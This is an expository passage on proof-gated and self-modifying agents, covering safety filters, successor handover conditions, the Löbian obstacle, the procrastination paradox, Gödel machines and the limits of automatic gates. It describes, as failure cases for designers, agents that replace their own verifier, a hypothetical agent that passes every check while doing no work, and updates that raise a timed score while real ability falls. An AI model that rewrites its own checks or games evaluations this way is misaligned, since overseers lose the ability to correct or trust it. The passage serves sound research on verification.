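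A predictive safety filter uses this property to protect a system from an untrusted controller, much as a verifier guards against an untrusted suggester. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a learning program proposes an action, and the filter looks for a plan that starts with that action and ends in the terminal set. If the filter finds one, it allows the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it takes the next action from the last plan it stored. The certificate comes from numerical optimisation instead of a formal proof, but the same fallback would work equally well for a proof gate.

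Many filters also adjust an unsafe action rather than reject it outright. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter changes the proposed action by the smallest amount that makes it safe. If a robot's proposed arm speed is one metre per second and the fastest safe speed is 0.9, the filter lowers it to 0.9. A suggester could similarly look for the nearest action it can prove, which would turn some missed proofs into small losses.

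The simple argument assumes that the model predicts the future exactly. With wind, measurement errors or imperfect knowledge, the filter must plan for a range of possible states that widens the further ahead it predicts. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) handles disturbances within known bounds. Its backup controller provably returns the system to the safe set within N steps and can start again from there.

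### Fail-safe trajectories for automated vehicles

In 2020, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff applied the same idea to automated driving. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory. A separate verifier computes everywhere other road users could go without breaking the traffic rules, and looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off the proposed one and ends in a safe state. If the verifier finds one, the car drives the first part of the proposal. If not, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous round.

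Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Every second, it tries to certify a plan to drive on for one more second and then brake, which takes 60 metres of clear road. Then a parked lorry hides everything more than 50 metres ahead. The car can't certify another second at full speed, so it starts the braking it certified a second ago, which doesn't depend on what is behind the lorry, and stops 10 metres short of the limit of its view.

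The last certified plan can also make a car too cautious. Suppose the car comes to a level crossing with no train in sight. After one more second of driving, it would be on the tracks, where it must not stop, but after three seconds it would be safely across. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that some filters test only one switching time. A filter that tests only whether the car could stop after one second would reject the crossing, although it is safe. A filter that can vary the switching time would certify the plan to drive for three seconds and then stop. The first filter's false rejection comes from testing the wrong statement, so more computing power would not prevent it.

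### How long progress lasts

In a proof-gated agent, this design changes the default in the target theorem. The agent compares each new plan π′ with the rest of its stored plan π instead of with doing nothing:

V(s, π′) ≥ V(s, π).

A plan's expected value already averages over everything that might happen next, so following the plan for a step doesn't change that value on average, and switching to a new plan can't lower it. So if the model is right, the expected value of the whole run is at least that of the first plan the agent certified, however many proofs it misses later. In the example of the town with the old bridge, a missed proof halfway through can leave a gap in the road only if the plan certified at the start already allowed for that risk.

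The stored plan is a fixed list of actions, so it is also easier to reason about than the default that caused trouble for Fallenstein and Soares, which included the agent's own future choices. But the stored plan is harder to beat than doing nothing, and as it improves, fewer new plans will beat it.

How much progress the agent makes depends on how far its plans reach. Suppose each certified plan contains m useful steps followed by a safe ending, and the agent tries to certify a new plan at every step. It has to begin the ending only after m misses in a row. If misses are independent and have chance q = 1 − p, the average number of attempts before this happens is

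(q^(−m) − 1)/(1 − q).

This is the watchmakers' formula with misses in place of successes. Only an unbroken run of misses stops this agent, and such a run is rare for the same reason that Tempus rarely finishes a watch.

| Useful steps in each plan (m) | Average attempts before stopping, p = 0.9 | Average attempts before stopping, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 110 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 51 |
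| 5 | 111,110 | 586 |

At p = 0.9 and m = 3, an agent that has just certified a plan has about a 96 per cent chance of getting through another 50 attempts without stopping, compared with 0.5 per cent for an agent that stops at its first miss.

The table is far too optimistic if misses have a common cause. If the car enters thick fog, or the agent's theory lacks an axiom for the next part of the task, the misses come one after another. The agent then takes at most m more useful steps, whatever its usual p. Clustering therefore hurts this agent, although it helps one that stops at its first miss.

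Once the agent reaches its safe ending, it can remain there indefinitely, but it makes no progress until it certifies something new. If an agent laying a water pipe has a certified plan for the next five houses and never certifies another, it connects those five and closes the valve. No house floods, but those beyond the fifth get no water. The agent is guaranteed to finish the project only if its stored plan reaches the goal, which requires a whole-plan proof.

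Longer plans need not be much harder to certify each time, because the agent can usually keep the middle of its old plan and prove only one further step and a new ending. The ending deserves the most attention because the guarantee of lasting safety depends on it. Stopping, for example, is a safe ending for a car in a parking bay but not in the fast lane. The family's agent may rely on cancelling the hotels for a full refund as its ending. If the refund is available only until day 20, the agent must either certify the rest of the trip or cancel before day 21.

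## Plans in which the agent replaces its own verifier

Most of the agents described so far keep the same verifier throughout a plan. An agent that can rewrite its own code may replace its verifier, for instance with a faster one. If the new version also acts only on proof, the old version must first prove that acting on the new version's proofs will turn out well. The old version can fail to find this proof however long it searches.

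### Four conditions for a handover

Suppose an agent runs a town's pumping station and considers installing a faster version of itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat the installation as an ordinary action, a, which needs a proof that it is at least as good as the default, d. After the installation, the successor observes o′ with probability P′(o′) and takes the action π′(o′). Its own default is d′(o′), and EU′ gives the expected utility of its choices. With probability P′(∗), the successor never gets to choose, for example because someone damages the computer, and the utility is then EU′∗.

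The agent reasons in a theory T, and the successor accepts proofs in a theory T′. The argument for the handover needs T to prove four things:

1. The value of the installation depends on what the successor does: EU(o, a) = P′(∗) EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum covers every possible observation.
2. Installing a successor that always took its default would be at least as good as the present default: P′(∗) EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) EU′(o′, d′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, d).
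3. Whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its default: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, d′(o′)).
4. Whatever T′ proves is true: for every statement φ(n) about a number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Suppose the present default is worth 0.5, the new default is worth 0.6 whatever the successor observes, and there is a 1 per cent chance of damage that leaves nothing of value. A successor that always took its default would be worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, so condition 2 holds. By condition 3, the real successor does at least as well, so the installation is worth at least 0.594 and the agent has its target theorem.

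Conditions 1 and 2 concern pumps and computers, and the agent can establish them from its model. For condition 3, the agent first proves from the successor's code that the successor departs from its default only when it has a valid proof in T′. It then derives condition 3 from condition 4 by the same argument that justified the first agent.

### Löb's theorem

In the simplest plan, the successor keeps the same theory, so T′ = T. Condition 4 then requires T to prove that its own theorems are true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

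The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of the usual kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves the implication, and add to T the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction derived from "φ is false" would give a proof of φ in T. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So "φ is false" leads to a contradiction, which means T proves φ.

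For the pumping station, let φ be the statement that no possible action is worse than the successor's default. If T satisfied condition 4 for itself, it would prove φ whatever that default is, and it would also prove 0 = 1. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, condition 4 fails, and the agent cannot complete the argument even for an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

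An agent with a very simple successor can avoid the general argument by running the successor on every possible observation and checking each proof itself. With three on-off sensors there are eight observations to try, but with 30 there are about a billion. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that a theory of trust should allow for successors whose actions the parent cannot predict. This requirement seems right, because an agent that could work out all its successor's decisions in advance would have little reason to build it.

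The obstacle also arises when the agent keeps its current code. Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the same code as a rewrite into an identical agent, so the obstacle affects any step whose value depends on the agent's own later decisions. The agent that wanted to demolish the old bridge could not prove that it would find the later proofs it needed. By Löb's theorem, it also could not prove in general that acting on those proofs would be good if it did find them.

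### Seven rewrites

An agent can get past the obstacle by having each successor use a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 adds axioms to the effect that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 does the same for T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can then prove condition 4 for a successor using T6, which can do the same for a successor using T5. After seven rewrites the agent is using T0, and this argument doesn't justify another rewrite.

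This limit differs from the gradual decay of p^n. If the agent has a 0.99 chance of finding each proof, it gets through seven rewrites 93.2 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through eight by this route is zero, although p^n would give 92.3 per cent. Retries, a better suggester or more computing time would bring the 93.2 per cent closer to 100 but would not make an eighth rewrite possible.

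A designer could start much higher in the sequence. A system that rewrote itself every day for a century would need to start at about T36525. Trusting that theory takes hardly more faith than trusting T7, because the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent also shows that every theory in the sequence is consistent. The limit may therefore be tolerable for a system with a known lifetime and few rewrites. But if the agent uses up one level each time it relies on its own next decision, and it decides once a second, T36525 lasts only about ten hours. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider the descending sequence a satisfactory solution.

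### A sequence of theories that never runs out

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence in which the numbers go up instead of down. As Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it, the theory T_n consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent.

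For any particular number, arithmetic can check the "if" condition by calculation. T7 proves that 7 encodes no such proof, and therefore that T8 is consistent. T8 does the same for T9, and so on without end. But arithmetic cannot prove that every number passes the check, because that would prove ZFC consistent. Löb's theorem therefore does not apply. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result. Such endless chains exist, but not if a single proof in arithmetic can show that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent.

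T0 is consistent if ZFC is. The proof starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number n would then encode the contradiction, and the extra axiom of T_n would add nothing to arithmetic. T_(n−1) would be arithmetic plus the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and so on down to T0, and ZFC can prove all these theories consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T0 really were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so would prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC cannot do.

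Consistency is weaker than truth, so this sequence supports rewrites only for some kinds of goal. Suppose T8 proved that the family's agent never commits more than 2,000 euros, but on some day the total did exceed 2,000. T8 could also prove that by calculation, so it would contradict itself. Therefore, if a consistent theory proves that something holds for every k, and a computer can check each case, the statement is true. Logicians call statements of this kind Π1. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which qualifies if a computer could in principle work out whether the world survives until any given time.

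| Goal, in a world a computer could simulate | Does Fallenstein's sequence cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never commit more than 2,000 euros | Yes | One bad day refutes it |
| Open the bridge by 1 June | Yes | A finite calculation settles it |
| Earn at least as much discounted reward as the default | Yes | A finite calculation refutes it if it is false |
| Open the bridge eventually | No | No finite wait refutes it |

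The third goal makes the sequence useful for agents that compare values. Suppose each day's rewards count half as much as the previous day's, and the total over all days is at most 1. After three days a new version has earned 0.3, and the remaining days can add at most 0.125. If the default would already have earned 0.5 by then, the new version's total must stay below the default's. Whenever a plan is worse than the default, a finite number of days is enough to show it, so a false claim that the plan is at least as good always has a finite refutation. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

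These rewrites reduce mathematical strength only a little. Each theory proves slightly more than the next, but Fallenstein shows that a standard measure of strength can drop only finitely many times along the sequence. After the last drop, every successor has the same strength by that measure.

Chains also exist for a stronger property, 1-consistency. A 1-consistent theory never proves a false statement that something will eventually happen, so such a chain could cover the goal of eventually opening the bridge. The next level, 2-consistency, would cover goals such as "from some year on, the river never floods again". But Łełyk and Walsh cite a proof by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that no computer program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

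Albert Visser constructed an endless chain of theories in which each theory proves, for each statement separately, that the statement is true if the next theory proves it. But his theories are not 1-consistent, meaning they prove that something will eventually happen when it never does.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple story to show what an agent might do if it relied on such a false promise. The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it presses the button by default, but it can instead do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

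If the agent's theory satisfies condition 4 for itself, the agent can prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button now. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or hold a proof that the button will still get pressed after further waiting. Whatever it proves is true, so the button gets pressed in both cases. The verifier accepts this proof. The same proof works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

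This agent never misses a proof, so its per-step proof rate is 1, yet it achieves nothing. The default alone would have pressed the button at once. A proof-gated agent is supposed to do at least as well as its default, but that guarantee fails here because the theory proves something false.

An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. An agent that starts with T7 and moves down one theory at each step can put off pressing the button seven times, but at the eighth step it has no argument for waiting and presses it.

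The paradox also depends on the agent's indifference to delay. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and at most 0.9 at the next step, waiting is worse, and no sound theory proves otherwise. A deadline also helps, although an agent that is indifferent to delay until then may wait until the last moment.

Sound proofs alone don't guarantee progress. Suppose the pumping agent's only goal is never to flood the town. It could pass every check for years by replacing itself each day with a new version, correctly proving that no flood will follow, and pumping no water. The target theorem therefore has to cover the agent's work as well as safety, for example by requiring it to deliver 1,000 cubic metres by noon.

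### Changing everything except the verifier

Designers can avoid much of this by keeping the verifier and its theory fixed. Because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the suggester works, an agent can replace its suggester freely without a proof, as long as the old verifier still checks the new one's proposals. The agent can then adopt better provers, but it stays limited to the axioms it started with. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests something similar, a second agent that may think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The restriction would also have to cover any separate machines the agent builds.

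Other researchers change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes logics meant to avoid this. Demski and colleagues drop the demand for proof and study agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They show that under certain assumptions such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One assumption is that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent judges it separately. Demski and colleagues concede that their result depends too heavily on this assumption. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle still runs into the procrastination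 paradox in almost the same form.

### A default that goes on searching

In a Gödel machine, the default is to keep running the current agent, which itself acts only on proof, so Schmidhuber's target theorem compares making a rewrite now with continuing to search for others. An advantage of this comparison is that the machine doesn't make a small improvement when waiting would be better, because it must first prove that the rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later.

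The same comparison makes the theorem hard to prove. Suppose a rewrite is worth 0.8, continuing to search is really worth 0.5, and the best possible policy is worth 1. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, a later search might find the contradiction, use it to "prove" any rewrite, and happen to choose the best one. Continuing would then be worth 1. To rule this out, the machine would have to prove its own theory consistent, which it cannot do. So it cannot prove that the rewrite is better than continuing, although it is. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistency, but people make that assumption about the machine, which cannot prove it. Accepting ties, as Schmidhuber's relaxed version of the theorem does, hardly helps, because the rewrite would still have to match the best possible policy.

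Fallenstein and Soares seem to go too far in concluding that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its default. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the greatest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. A machine that starts pressing now earns the maximum at every step, while one that keeps searching loses at least one reward and can never make it up, even if it finds the perfect policy by accident. A short proof therefore shows that starting now is better. But few actions in ordinary life are provably the best possible, so the agent's proofs are usually easier if its default makes no further decisions.

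### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Löb's theorem blocks one way of justifying a self-change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a broader limit on automatic gates, including test suites and AI reviewers. No gate that always returns a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other change.

The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. Let a program score 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that brings no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. The gate still fails if it can toss coins but must be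 right at least two times in three in every case, or if it only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

A sound proof gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every change that has a valid proof, but no computer can list every true improvement, because confirming that the current program scores 0 may require knowing that it will run forever. This doesn't show how often a real agent would miss an improvement it needed. Moser and colleagues stress that their theorems concern the worst case, and a gate could miss infinitely many strange programs while accepting nearly all the useful ones.

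The statistical certificates of Wu and colleagues give designers some control over the balance, but all the changes in a run share one limit on risk. If the limit is a 5 per cent chance of accepting any bad change, and 100 changes share it equally, each gets only 0.05 per cent. A longer run therefore needs stronger evidence for each change and is likely to miss more small improvements.

Both properties can hold together when the score has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. Suppose each program gets one second to output 1, and there are 100 proposals. The gate can run the current program and all the proposals in 101 seconds, then pick a proposal that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. The self-referential program is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate before answering, so it exceeds its one second and scores 0.

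However, the guarantee covers only the score under the time limit, and over many updates that score can rise while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct an example with 20 tasks, all of which the original program solves, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate's verdict on the timed score was correct for every update, but a longer time limit would have exposed the loss. They therefore recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. It is an open question how far a program could drift between these checks if its proposals adapted to the schedule.
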